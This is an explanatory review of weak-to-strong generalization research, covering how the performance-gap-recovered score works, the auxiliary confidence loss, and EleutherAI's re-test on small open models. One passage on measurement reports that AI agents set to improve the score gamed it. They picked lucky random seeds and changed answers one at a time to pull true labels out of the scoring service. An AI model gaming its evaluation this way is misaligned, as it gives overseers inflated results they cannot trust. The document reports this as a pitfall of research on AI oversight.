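# Re-tests of the auxiliary confidence loss and bootstrapping in weak-to-strong generalization

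## What is weak-to-strong training, and how is a technique scored?

In weak-to-strong training, a large pretrained model learns a task from labels produced by a smaller, less capable model. Nobody can yet directly study how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setup as a stand-in in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They found that the larger model usually becomes more accurate than the smaller one, but remains well short of the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct labels. They also proposed ways to narrow this gap. Other researchers have since tested two of these, the auxiliary confidence loss and bootstrapping, on new data and new models, with mixed results.

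### The three training runs

An experiment needs a task with correct labels, such as deciding whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The researchers then fine-tune three models, which means they take models pretrained on a large body of data and train them further on the task.

1. The *weak supervisor* is a small model that learns from correct labels. Its predictions on examples outside its training data are the *weak labels*.
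2. The *strong student* is a larger model that learns from the weak labels and never sees a correct one.
3. The *strong ceiling* is the score of another copy of the larger model, which learns from correct labels. It stands for what the larger model can do on the task when the supervision is good.

*Naive fine-tuning* trains the student on the weak labels with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and adds nothing else. It is the baseline for every technique.

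The supervisor and the student must train on different examples. A supervisor can often reproduce the correct labels of examples it trained on, so a student given its labels for those examples would be learning partly from correct labels. Burns and colleagues split each of their text datasets in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other for the student. They kept examples that shared a question or a premise in the same half. The weak labels on text were soft, meaning that the student received the supervisor's probability (say 0.8) rather than a yes or no. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing, and the weak label was the single move that the supervisor rated most likely. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that later repeated the text experiments with open models, split the data into four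 parts: one for the supervisor, one for the student, a validation set with weak labels for deciding when to stop training the student, and a test set with correct labels.

Developers steer current models largely through human judgements of their output. A person who cannot follow a million lines of code cannot reliably say whether the code is safe, so the labels for such work will contain errors. In the experiment, the small model is the analogue of that person. Researchers hope that the large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and that flawed labels are enough to point it to the right task. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the role of pretraining in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They ran the setup on hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and found that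 students began to beat their supervisors only once pretraining had gone far enough.

Using models in place of people makes experiments cheap and lets researchers check the student against the correct answers, which would be impossible when people supervise superhuman models. But Burns and colleagues list two ways their setup may be too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, whereas today's large models aren't specifically trained to imitate small ones. Second, the pretraining text already contains people doing tasks much like the test tasks, so the knowledge may be easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge would be. Both would inflate the reported scores.

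### Performance gap recovered

The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

A PGR of 0 means the student is only as good as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling. A negative PGR means the student is worse than its supervisor.

Results from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) illustrate the calculation. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a GPT-2 supervisor scored 64.70%. A Qwen-14B student naively fine-tuned on its labels scored 77.90%, and the same model fine-tuned on correct labels scored 93.40%. The student closed 13.2 points of the 28.7-point gap between the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels, a PGR of 46% (13.2 / 28.7).

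They repeated the experiment with a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, which scored 83.80%. The student reached 88.10% under the same ceiling, for a PGR of 45%. This is almost identical to the PGR with the GPT-2 supervisor, even though the GPT-2 student gained 13.2 points on its supervisor and the Qwen-1.8B student gained only 4.3. The Qwen-1.8B student was also ten points more accurate. Each point of student accuracy adds 3.5 points of PGR with the GPT-2 supervisor, but more than 10 with Qwen-1.8B, because the gap between that supervisor and the ceiling is only 9.6 points.

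This matters because accuracy is noisy. On a test set of 1,000 examples, an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about one point from the sampling of test questions alone. If the gap is ten points, a one-point error in accuracy becomes an error of roughly ten points in PGR, which is enough to make a useless technique look promising. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives a milder example from real runs, where an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 became a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042.

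PGR breaks down when the strong ceiling is barely above the weak model's score, or below it. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) leaves some PGR cells empty because the weak model beat the strong ceiling, which makes the denominator negative. One of its ceilings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is only 7.4% accuracy, so the gap is at most 7.4 points and each point of student accuracy changes PGR by at least 13 percentage points. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left almost no gap to measure. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) make the related theoretical point that beating the supervisor and reaching the ceiling are separate benchmarks, and success on one does not imply success on the other.

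None of this affects which of two students is better on a given dataset. A technique and naive fine-tuning share a supervisor and a ceiling, so the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher PGR, as long as the ceiling is above the supervisor. Problems arise when comparing the size of a gain across datasets or averaging PGR over many of them, because datasets with narrow gaps dominate the average. Burns and colleagues took the median over their text datasets, which reduces this problem. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) concludes that the differences in PGR between its weak models "do not provide meaningful insights".

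Studies also differ in the scores they put into the formula. EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, while most others use accuracy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the score of small models already tuned for instructions or chat as the weak score. A PGR of 40% in one paper and 50% in another may therefore be very weak evidence of which method is better.

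PGR does not compare the weak-to-strong student with a strong model trained directly on the correct labels used to train the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second score for this, which is the error of the directly trained model divided by the error of the student. A score below 1 means that the directly trained model made fewer errors, so using a weak supervisor wasted computation. This comparison matters less for the intended application, where people could not supply correct labels for the hard cases, but it is a fair test for anyone who wants to use the method today.

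Finally, researchers can raise PGR without learning anything general. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, let AI agents at Anthropic search for better methods with PGR as the target and unlimited access to the scoring service. Some agents tried many random seeds (arbitrary numbers that set a run's initial conditions), kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Others changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Human researchers are unlikely to extract labels this way, but they can easily do a milder form of seed selection by trying settings until the test score looks good. Burns and colleagues checked their students against the true labels many times while developing their methods, and held back GPT-4 and about half of the text datasets to guard against this problem.

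### What naive fine-tuning achieved in 2023

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models of the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude, and paired small models with large ones in three settings. In the first, they converted 22 text datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment into balanced yes-or-no tasks, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the second, the model had to name the best first move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these models to train chat assistants, and the data here came from the training of ChatGPT's reward models.

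| Setting | PGR of naive fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text datasets | above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for small supervisor-student gaps | falls |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | about 10%; almost never above 20% | roughly constant |

PGR was positive almost everywhere, which is surprising because naive fine-tuning doesn't train the student to do better than its labels. PGR varied a good deal, however, and so did the room for improvement. The hardest text case paired the smallest supervisor with the largest student and had a median PGR of about 25%. Larger students recovered a larger share of their gap on text but a smaller share in chess, which suggests that in chess a greater distance between the two models lowers PGR.

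In the chess experiments, the pretraining data included chess games, so the models could play before any fine-tuning. Some strong students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model without fine-tuning. PGR can miss this kind of loss because it measures progress from the supervisor's level and ignores the student's starting level. A student that beats its supervisor gets a positive PGR even if training on the weak labels made it worse at the task.

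Reward modeling is the setting closest to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst scores. The low scores seem not to be specific to OpenAI's models or data. Two members of the team of Wen and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on public chat-preference data, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, and the highest PGR they reached was 0.23. Their test set included data unlike the training data, so the figure is not strictly comparable with OpenAI's, but it is of similar size.

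### Overfitting to weak labels

Naive fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the weak labels, including the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data and enough capacity, the student would copy the supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. So the method works only because the student does not fully reproduce the weak labels.

The student picks up the supervisor's habits of error and applies them to new examples, whereas a model that overfits in the usual sense memorises individual training examples and does badly on new ones. This can happen before the student has seen any example twice. Burns and colleagues tracked their reward models' accuracy against the ground truth during training. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, accuracy typically climbed throughout. When the gap was larger, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of a single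 pass through the data.

To estimate how much performance was lost, they stopped each student when its accuracy on the true labels was highest. In reward modeling, this added about 5 points of PGR. On text, it added 15 points over training to the end, and 10 over stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest, which is the rule that could be used in practice. Stopping by true-label accuracy isn't a usable method, because the problem assumes those labels are unavailable. It also picks the highest point on a noisy curve, so the gains are probably slightly overstated. Still, the figures give a rough idea of how much PGR better stopping alone could add.

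A second sign of imitation is that the student agrees with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of test examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student has repeated a mistake on at least 10% of the examples. Burns and colleagues found this pattern in all three settings, often by a noticeable margin. But they also found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to fit them.

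Later theoretical work partly explains this. Li and Cai show that a student that is linear in its labels learns the supervisor errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how well its student will do. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes training over time in a simplified model with plentiful data. At a suitable early stopping point, the student fits all the training examples whose weak labels are correct and none of those whose labels are wrong. In the paper's experiments, training past that phase often lowered accuracy to near the supervisor's level or below it. It is less clear how closely large language models follow this pattern, but the rise and fall look much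 like the reward-modeling curves.

### The two techniques and what counts as a re-test

The auxiliary confidence loss changes the student's training target to a mix of the weak label and the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Bootstrapping trains a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels produced by the one before.

A re-test compares either technique with naive fine-tuning, using the same original supervisor and final student for both, on data or models that Burns and colleagues did not use. EleutherAI's experiments qualify because they use new models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student, though most of the datasets are the original ones. Experiments by Lang and colleagues also qualify, since they ran the confidence loss to compare it with their own method. Re-tests often arise this way, which calls for some caution because researchers have more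 reason to tune their own method than the one they hope to beat. An experiment that compares a technique only with the weak supervisor does not qualify, because naive fine-tuning usually beats the supervisor too.

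## How does the auxiliary confidence loss work, and what did it first achieve?

The auxiliary confidence loss trains the student towards the weak labels, as naive fine-tuning does, and also towards whichever answer the student currently favours. Burns and colleagues assumed that a large pretrained model is often right where its supervisor is wrong, and they designed the loss to let the model keep those answers. They reported large gains on text for their largest students, but slightly worse results than naive fine-tuning for small students and reduced performance on some datasets.

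### The loss in two forms

Take a yes-or-no task. Let f be the student's probability of "yes" and w the weak label, which is the supervisor's probability of "yes". Let r be the student's prediction after rounding: r is 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, r)

Here CE(f, y) = −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f), the usual penalty for predicting f when the target is y. With α = 0 the second term disappears, leaving naive fine-tuning. With α = 1 the student would train only on its own guesses.

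Cross-entropy is linear in y, so the two terms collapse into one:

L = CE(f, (1 − α) · w + α · r)

The technique is therefore ordinary cross-entropy with an altered label. This form is easier to reason about because the gradient with respect to the student's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is f minus the target. Each step moves f towards the target, with a gradient proportional to the distance between them.

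Suppose the weak label is 0.30 and the student predicts 0.80, which rounds to 1. Under naive fine-tuning, the target is 0.30, so training pushes the prediction down towards a value 0.50 below it. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training still pushes the prediction down, but the gap is only 0.15, and the student can settle at 0.65, which is still on the opposite side of 0.5 from the weak label. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, slightly above the student's prediction, so training pushes the prediction further from the weak label.

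The rounding is essential. If the target used the student's unrounded 0.80 as a fixed label, the gradient would be (1 − α)(f − w), the naive gradient multiplied by a constant. The student would still approach the weak label, but more slowly.

### When the student can overrule a weak label

Say that a student overrules its supervisor when the weak label is below 0.5 but the target is above 0.5. If the student's prediction rounds to 1, the target is (1 − α) · w + α, which exceeds 0.5 when

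w > (0.5 − α) / (1 − α)

| α | Target if the student rounds to 1 | Weak labels for which the target is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8w + 0.2 | above 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5w + 0.5 | any above 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25w + 0.75 | all |

At α = 0.2, then, the student can overrule only a supervisor that is close to undecided, but at α = 0.75 it can overrule even a completely certain one. The same is true when the student's prediction rounds to 0.

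α = 0.5 is a borderline case, where the result depends on whether the weak labels are soft or hard. A supervisor's probability is practically never exactly 0, so with soft labels the student's own prediction can always outweigh the supervisor's. If an experimenter rounds the weak labels to 0 or 1, a disagreement produces a target of exactly 0.5, which trains the student to be undecided. Burns and colleagues used soft labels on text, so a re-test with hard labels and α = 0.5 tests a noticeably weaker version of the technique.

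The formula doesn't account for whether the student is right. Suppose the correct answer is "no", the weak label is again 0.30, and the student is at 0.55. Naive fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.30 and correct the mistake. If 0.55 rounds to 1, the confidence loss instead sets the target at 0.65 (α = 0.5) or 0.825 (α = 0.75), and both move the student further from the correct answer. Because of the rounding, a student prediction of 0.55 changes the target as much as one of 0.99 would.

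With a weak label of 0.30, α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the student's prediction settles at 0.65 if it starts above the threshold and at 0.15 if it starts below. Small differences early in training can therefore decide the student's final answer on an example.

A real model shares its weights across all examples, so the loss's average effect depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees with the supervisor. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. A student that is more accurate than its supervisor must therefore be right in more than half of their disagreements, and a loss that preserves the student's answers in those cases will keep more right answers than wrong ones. If the student is only slightly better, it is right in close to half of the disagreements, so the loss has little to gain. This would explain why the loss did best when the gap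 between the two models was large.

### The threshold and the warm-up

Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold t separately for each batch, so that exactly half of its examples count as "yes". Their text batches had 32 examples, so the 16 with the highest f get r = 1 and the other 16 get r = 0. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student whose predictions all lay between 0.6 and 0.9 would have them all rounded to 1, and the loss could push it towards answering "yes" to everything.

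The rule also makes the student's "own prediction" depend on the rest of the batch. A prediction of 0.80 rounds to 0 if most predictions in the batch are higher. In the worked example above, the target at α = 0.5 would then be 0.15 instead of 0.65.

This causes errors even when the dataset is perfectly balanced. A random batch of 32 rarely contains exactly 16 "yes" examples, and the count is off by about 2.2 on average. Even a student that ranked every example correctly would therefore get roughly 7% of its rounded labels wrong. These errors fall on the examples nearest the threshold and are more common in smaller batches.

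The half-and-half rule uses information that naive fine-tuning does not, which is how common each answer is. Some of the technique's advantage could come from this information, but the paper's appendix suggests that it usually does not. The balancing step had "a small or neutral effect" for most datasets and pairs of models, and brought a significant improvement in a few settings. This finding concerns only the choice of threshold, not the confidence loss itself.

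For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of positive answers from the supervisor's predictions. Their released code does this for every batch, so if the weak labels in a batch average 0.3, about 30% of the student's predictions round to 1. EleutherAI, which processed one example at a time, set the threshold at the median of the student's latest 32 predictions. Burns and colleagues consider the balancing practical only for tasks with few classes.

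The other safeguard is a warm-up. In the paper, α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. At the start of fine-tuning, the student has not yet learned what the task is, so a high α would reinforce guesses that are close to arbitrary. During the warm-up, the student learns mostly from the weak labels. Training on text lasted two passes through the data, so the warm-up ends 40% of the way through the first pass. A student with a maximum of 0.75 reaches α = 0.5, where it can overrule almost any label, after about 13% of training.

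The released code follows a different schedule. By default, α has a maximum of 0.5 and warms up over the first 10% of training. During the warm-up, the code multiplies the maximum by the fraction of training completed, so α rises only from 0 to 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5. The developers warn in the accompanying notes that the code is not well tested and does not use exactly the paper's settings, though in their experience it gives qualitatively similar results with large size gaps and multiple seeds. Running the defaults therefore tests a method similar but not identical to the published one. The mention of multiple seeds also suggests that a single run may not be enough to see the effect.

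### Other ways to reward confidence

Burns and colleagues tried simpler losses first considered in semi-supervised learning, where models learn partly from unlabelled data. These keep the ordinary cross-entropy on the weak labels and add a term that rewards any prediction far from 0.5. One version uses the squared distance, −(f − 0.5)². Another uses the entropy of the prediction, which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. (The paper prints the entropy term with the opposite sign, which would reward indecision, so this is presumably a typing error.)

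Both helped in preliminary experiments with linear probes, where the researchers freeze the pretrained model and train only a new output layer. When they fine-tuned the whole model, both generally did worse than the loss with rounded predictions. They also saw negative results from confidence losses when the classes were highly unbalanced or when they left out the balancing step. These results are slightly at odds with their remark that balancing usually made little difference, and they are a reason for caution about re-tests that omit it.

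EleutherAI points out that replacing the rounded prediction in the main loss with the unrounded one, and letting gradients flow through it, turns the second term into exactly an entropy penalty. The two versions behave very differently near the threshold. When the student's prediction is 0.55, the rounded target pushes it upward by 0.45 per unit of weight, while the entropy penalty pushes it by 0.05. At 0.80 the pushes are about equal, at 0.20 and 0.22. The rounded version thus strongly pushes predictions near the threshold to one side, whereas the entropy version mostly strengthens predictions that are already fairly confident. It is unclear whether this explains the rounded version's better results, since an early push can just as well be in the wrong direction.

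The *product loss* instead uses a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities for each answer, rescaled to sum to 1. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.80, the products are 0.24 for "yes" and 0.14 for "no", so the target for "yes" is 0.63. With the student at 0.55, the target is 0.34. This loss always pushes the student towards the supervisor's preferred answer, so it never reinforces a disagreement, but a confident student changes its answer more slowly.

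In preliminary experiments, the product loss consistently beat naive fine-tuning on two text tasks but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no improvement. Burns and colleagues still thought the product loss might be useful, because it needs no batch threshold and might work for text generation tasks. They did not tune these alternatives thoroughly, so their ranking is weak evidence of what each could achieve.

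### The original results on text

In the most extreme pairing, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR over the 22 text datasets from about 25% with naive fine-tuning to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap, even with the smallest supervisors.

The paper's introduction reports a smaller gain from the confidence loss, about 30 points instead of 55. When a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, naive fine-tuning typically recovers about half of the gap, and the confidence loss recovers nearly 80%. Both gains are large by the standards of this literature, but the loss triples PGR only in the comparison with the 55-point gain.

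The loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for the smaller students, and on some datasets it failed to help or did harm. Burns and colleagues report that this typically happened when the gap between supervisor and student was small, or when larger models did worse on a dataset even when trained on correct labels. The second case makes sense because the loss reinforces the large model's own predictions, which get worse with scale on those datasets. A median over 22 datasets can rise steeply while results on several of them decline, so it is a poor guide to how the loss will do on any particular new task.

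Burns and colleagues trained the largest students with α = 0.75 and the others with 0.5, so the published curves mix the effect of a more capable student with that of a loss that gives more weight to the student's own predictions. Some of the growth in benefit with student size may come from the higher α. However, they did not use GPT-4 when tuning, so its result is unlikely to come from choosing settings that suited it.

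Burns and colleagues also compared the loss with prompting on seven of the text tasks. In prompting, the student sees five examples with weak labels and is not fine-tuned. For the largest students, prompting matched or beat naive fine-tuning, so naive fine-tuning is not a very demanding baseline at that scale. The confidence loss still generally did better than prompting, and they report that it did far better for small and medium-sized students.

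Two further measurements suggest that the loss works as intended, by reducing the student's imitation of the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement between student and supervisor fell significantly, and most of the fall came from examples the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels it was trained on.

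The second measurement compared two rules for early stopping: best accuracy on true labels and agreement with weak labels. For large supervisor-student gaps, stopping by true labels gave a PGR 15 points higher under naive fine-tuning, but only about 5 points higher under the confidence loss. If naive students lose those points by overfitting to weak labels, the confidence loss removes about two thirds of the effect. The result also suggests that the loss will show a smaller advantage in a re-test that gives the naive baseline an unusually good stopping rule.

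### Supervisors whose mistakes are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also used artificial weak labels to test what happens when the student can easily predict its supervisor's errors. They began with naive training alone. They gave the student all of a pretrained model's internal features for SciQ questions and the supervisor only some of them. The student could therefore represent the supervisor's exact rule, and it barely improved on the supervisor's accuracy. When they replaced these labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

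They then fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. Each set had flipped labels for a different group of prompts: the longest, the shortest, those on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between these sets. With errors from a real weak model, the confidence loss reduced the overfitting that often occurs later in training. Models overfit to errors on the longest prompts much faster. With random errors, generalization often kept improving throughout training.

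In their harshest test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer, so the student could match every weak label (once rounded) just by reading it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003 with naive fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence loss.

As Burns and colleagues note, the loss still beat the baseline and achieved some real generalization on several tasks. But the uncertainty on the average is more than twice the average itself, and nearly all of the original benefit has gone. The formula shows why the benefit shrank. If the weak label is 0.30 and the student has already learned to predict 0.30, its prediction will normally round to 0, and with α = 0.5 the target becomes 0.15. The loss then makes the student more confident in its supervisor's answer. It can protect disagreements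 that exist when the warm-up ends, but it cannot create them. This is a serious limitation for the intended application, where students may easily predict their supervisors' errors.

### Chess, reward modeling and smaller models

All of these results are for text classification. Burns and colleagues report no accuracy or PGR for the confidence loss on chess puzzles or ChatGPT reward modeling. Their best methods were bootstrapping for chess and, for reward modeling, extra training on the conversations without the human ratings. They do say that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings. EleutherAI says the paper found the loss effective on text but not on chess, but the published figures don't show how the loss performed on chess.

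The loss is hard to apply to chess because the student must write out a move, and there is no simple equivalent of rounding half of a batch to "yes". Reward modeling is a choice between two answers, so the formula applies directly, which makes the lack of a published score more surprising. Later experiments in either setting have no original score to reproduce.

Model size also limits the gain to expect from re-tests on text. EleutherAI estimated where its own models would fall on the original curves, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. An 8-billion-parameter student would then correspond to about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute, and a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor to about 1/16,000,000. The confidence loss makes little difference in that region of the original plot. The conversion is rough, but a re-test with small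 open models that finds only a slight gain would be consistent with what Burns and colleagues reported, and would provide little evidence about whether the large gain at GPT-4's scale is real.

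## Does the confidence loss help small open models across many text datasets?

On small open models, the confidence loss probably helps a little on most text datasets and hurts on a minority. The best evidence comes from Scherlis and colleagues (2024) at EleutherAI, who found that it beat naive fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets. It is much less certain that the loss raises the average score, because the declines on the other five datasets seem to have been larger than the typical gain.

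### EleutherAI's experiment

Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, a larger model from a different developer. EleutherAI used the 22 datasets of Burns and colleagues, counting SciQ twice (with and without a supporting passage), and added two more, for a total of 25. All three models scored above 0.999 ROC AUC on three of the ETHICS datasets, which concern moral judgements, and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. EleutherAI left these four out of the comparison. Such high scores are surprising for a model with half a billion parameters, and the formatting may have given away the answers.

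EleutherAI fine-tuned all models for three epochs (passes through the data) with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices had rank 8, so the student had far fewer trainable parameters than it would in full fine-tuning. This might make it harder for the student to copy its supervisor's errors, leaving less for the confidence loss to correct, but EleutherAI did not test this. The loss used α = 0.5, soft weak labels and the running-median threshold.

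The researchers kept each student's checkpoint with the highest AUC against held-out weak labels. In the original text experiments, this rule raised the PGR of naive fine-tuning by about 5 points compared with training to the end. EleutherAI's baseline is therefore somewhat harder to beat than one without early stopping.

The comparison uses ROC AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the examples. AUC would not change if the confidence loss pushed every prediction further from 0.5 but kept the order the same. It also would not change if the loss only corrected a student's tendency to predict "yes" too often, although accuracy could rise considerably. So any gain in AUC means that the student has become better at distinguishing correct examples from incorrect ones.

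EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, so its headline result, a PGR above zero on all 21 datasets, comes from students trained with that loss. To measure the loss's effect, the researchers also trained students with plain cross-entropy.

### What 16 out of 21 implies

EleutherAI ran two significance tests on the differences between the losses. The count of 16 out of 21 is enough to calculate a third, the sign test. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the loss made no difference.

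| Test | What it takes into account | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | how many datasets improved | 0.013 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | how many improved, and how the changes rank by size | 0.079 |
| Paired t-test | the actual size of each change | 0.135 |

The evidence is weaker in tests that take more account of the size of the changes. The Wilcoxon test, which ranks the 21 changes from smallest (1) to largest (21) regardless of direction, gives a rough idea of why. Declines of typical size would have an average rank of 11. The p-value of 0.079 implies an average rank of about 15 for the five declines and about 10 for the 16 gains. The confidence loss seems to have produced many small gains and a few larger declines.

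The t-test alone could not have shown this, since one very large gain can also make a t-test inconclusive by increasing the variation. But its result is consistent with this. For example, gains of one point on 16 datasets and declines of two points on five would give a p-value of about 0.16. The average gain would be only 0.3 points, even though three quarters of the datasets would improve.

EleutherAI's p-value of 0.135 means the average gain was about 1.1 standard errors above zero. The standard deviation of the changes was therefore about four times the average gain, so the average is a very poor predictor of the change on any single dataset.

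EleutherAI concluded that there was no strong evidence of a positive mean or median effect. It tested the median with the Wilcoxon test, which is a valid test of the median only if the changes are spread symmetrically around it, and they probably are not. The sign test does not need this assumption. I therefore think the evidence that the loss helps on a typical dataset is somewhat stronger than EleutherAI concluded, but I agree that the evidence for a higher average is weak.

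There are two reasons to discount even the sign test. First, the datasets are not independent. SciQ appears twice, two datasets are about sentiment, and several test reading comprehension. If one copy of SciQ is dropped and it was one of the gains, the count becomes 15 out of 20 and the p-value rises to 0.021. If the 21 datasets carry only as much information as 16 independent ones, 12 of which improved, the p-value is 0.038. Second, the tests are one-sided, so they check only for improvement. Burns and colleagues had found slight harm in smaller students, so a two-sided test would have been reasonable, and it would double every p-value in the table.

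All 21 comparisons also share one supervisor and one student. More datasets cannot show whether the result would hold for another pair of models.

The declines matter in practice because someone with only weak labels could not tell which datasets they occur on. EleutherAI similarly concludes from the variation in its results that people supervising a superhuman model would need a "validation set" of labels more reliable than their ordinary judgements, to check that the model had generalized as they intended.

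### Two other losses

EleutherAI also tried the entropy penalty, which replaces the student's rounded prediction with the unrounded one, and a *confidence-window loss*. The confidence-window loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the weak labels, but it skips examples on which the student's confidence exceeds the median confidence of the weak labels. If the weak labels' median distance from 0.5 is 0.3, the loss skips any example for which the student predicts 0.85, whatever the weak label.

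The window protects a student's confident disagreements with its supervisor, as the confidence loss does, but never pushes the student further towards its own answer, so it helps test whether protection alone is enough. Neither alternative convincingly beat cross-entropy. EleutherAI found possible signs of a consistent benefit only with the confidence loss, but that was the best of three attempts, and the best of three will look good by chance more often than a single attempt would.

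### Does model size explain the small effect?

EleutherAI argues that its result agrees with the original paper, because the original curves show little effect from the confidence loss for models of this size. The argument depends on EleutherAI's estimate that GPT-4 used about 60,000 times the training compute of Llama 3 8B.

OpenAI has not confirmed the figure of 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4, but an error there would matter fairly little, because the ratio would still be about 16,000 at 1 trillion parameters.

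EleutherAI also assumes that the number of training tokens (word fragments) grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. This assumption matters far more. Developers often train small open models on much more text per parameter than large ones. If Llama 3 8B had been trained on as many tokens as GPT-4, GPT-4 would have used only 250 times as much compute, which is also the ratio of their sizes. Llama would then be much further up the original curves, nearer the large students that gained most from the loss.

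But the same change would shrink the compute gap between supervisor and student. Llama 3 8B has 16 times as many parameters as Qwen1.5 0.5B, so it used 256 times the compute under EleutherAI's assumptions, or 16 times if both models were trained on the same amount of text. The original models spanned seven orders of magnitude in compute, and the largest gains came from the widest gaps. On either assumption, EleutherAI's two models are much closer in compute than the pair for which the loss nearly closed the performance gap, so the argument holds even if the compute estimate is far off.

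The two results agree only roughly. Burns and colleagues found that the loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students, whereas EleutherAI found a slight gain. Both effects are small enough that noise or differences in training could explain the discrepancy.

EleutherAI acknowledges that its negative results may not hold for larger models. Later text experiments do little to settle this, because many use students about the same size as EleutherAI's. For instance, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the confidence loss and bootstrapping as baselines, with supervisors of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and students of 7 and 8 billion.

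### OpenAI's code release

Burns and colleagues announced their work in December 2023, and OpenAI's public repository contains a version of the experiment for open models. Its full comparison uses seven models, from GPT-2, with about 0.1 billion parameters, to Qwen-14B. By EleutherAI's rule for compute, the largest gap between two of these models is about 13,000-fold. That is about 50 times the largest gap in EleutherAI's own experiment, but still much smaller than the range in Burns and colleagues' paper.

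Ecoffet, Joglekar and colleagues, who wrote the repository's code, published the expected results there as accuracy plots for five datasets: SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA, Amazon reviews and Anthropic's human-preference data. They also reported the median PGR for each loss. The median covers all pairs in which the larger model has the higher ceiling, so GPT-2 supervising GPT-2-medium counts as much as GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B. A benefit that appears only at the widest gaps between models may therefore barely change the median.

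The default test in the repository's original script is also too small. It compares naive fine-tuning with the confidence loss using GPT-2 as supervisor, GPT-2-XL as student, a single seed and only 200 test examples. At 80% accuracy, 200 examples give a standard error of 2.8 points, so a two-point difference in either direction from one run is almost no evidence about the loss. The newer script defaults to as many as 10,000 test examples, which cuts the error to 0.4 points where a dataset is large enough.

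### Has the student already shown what it knows?

EleutherAI's second explanation for its small effects is that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, no change to the loss could add much.

The main support is that many other interventions failed. Besides changing the loss and retraining students on their own labels, the researchers fitted probes, which are simple classifiers, to the internal activations of the pretrained Llama model. They tried using the probes' predictions directly, training students on those predictions, and removing the 10% of training examples on which a probe's prediction differed most from the weak label. All of these did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training, though the probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets.

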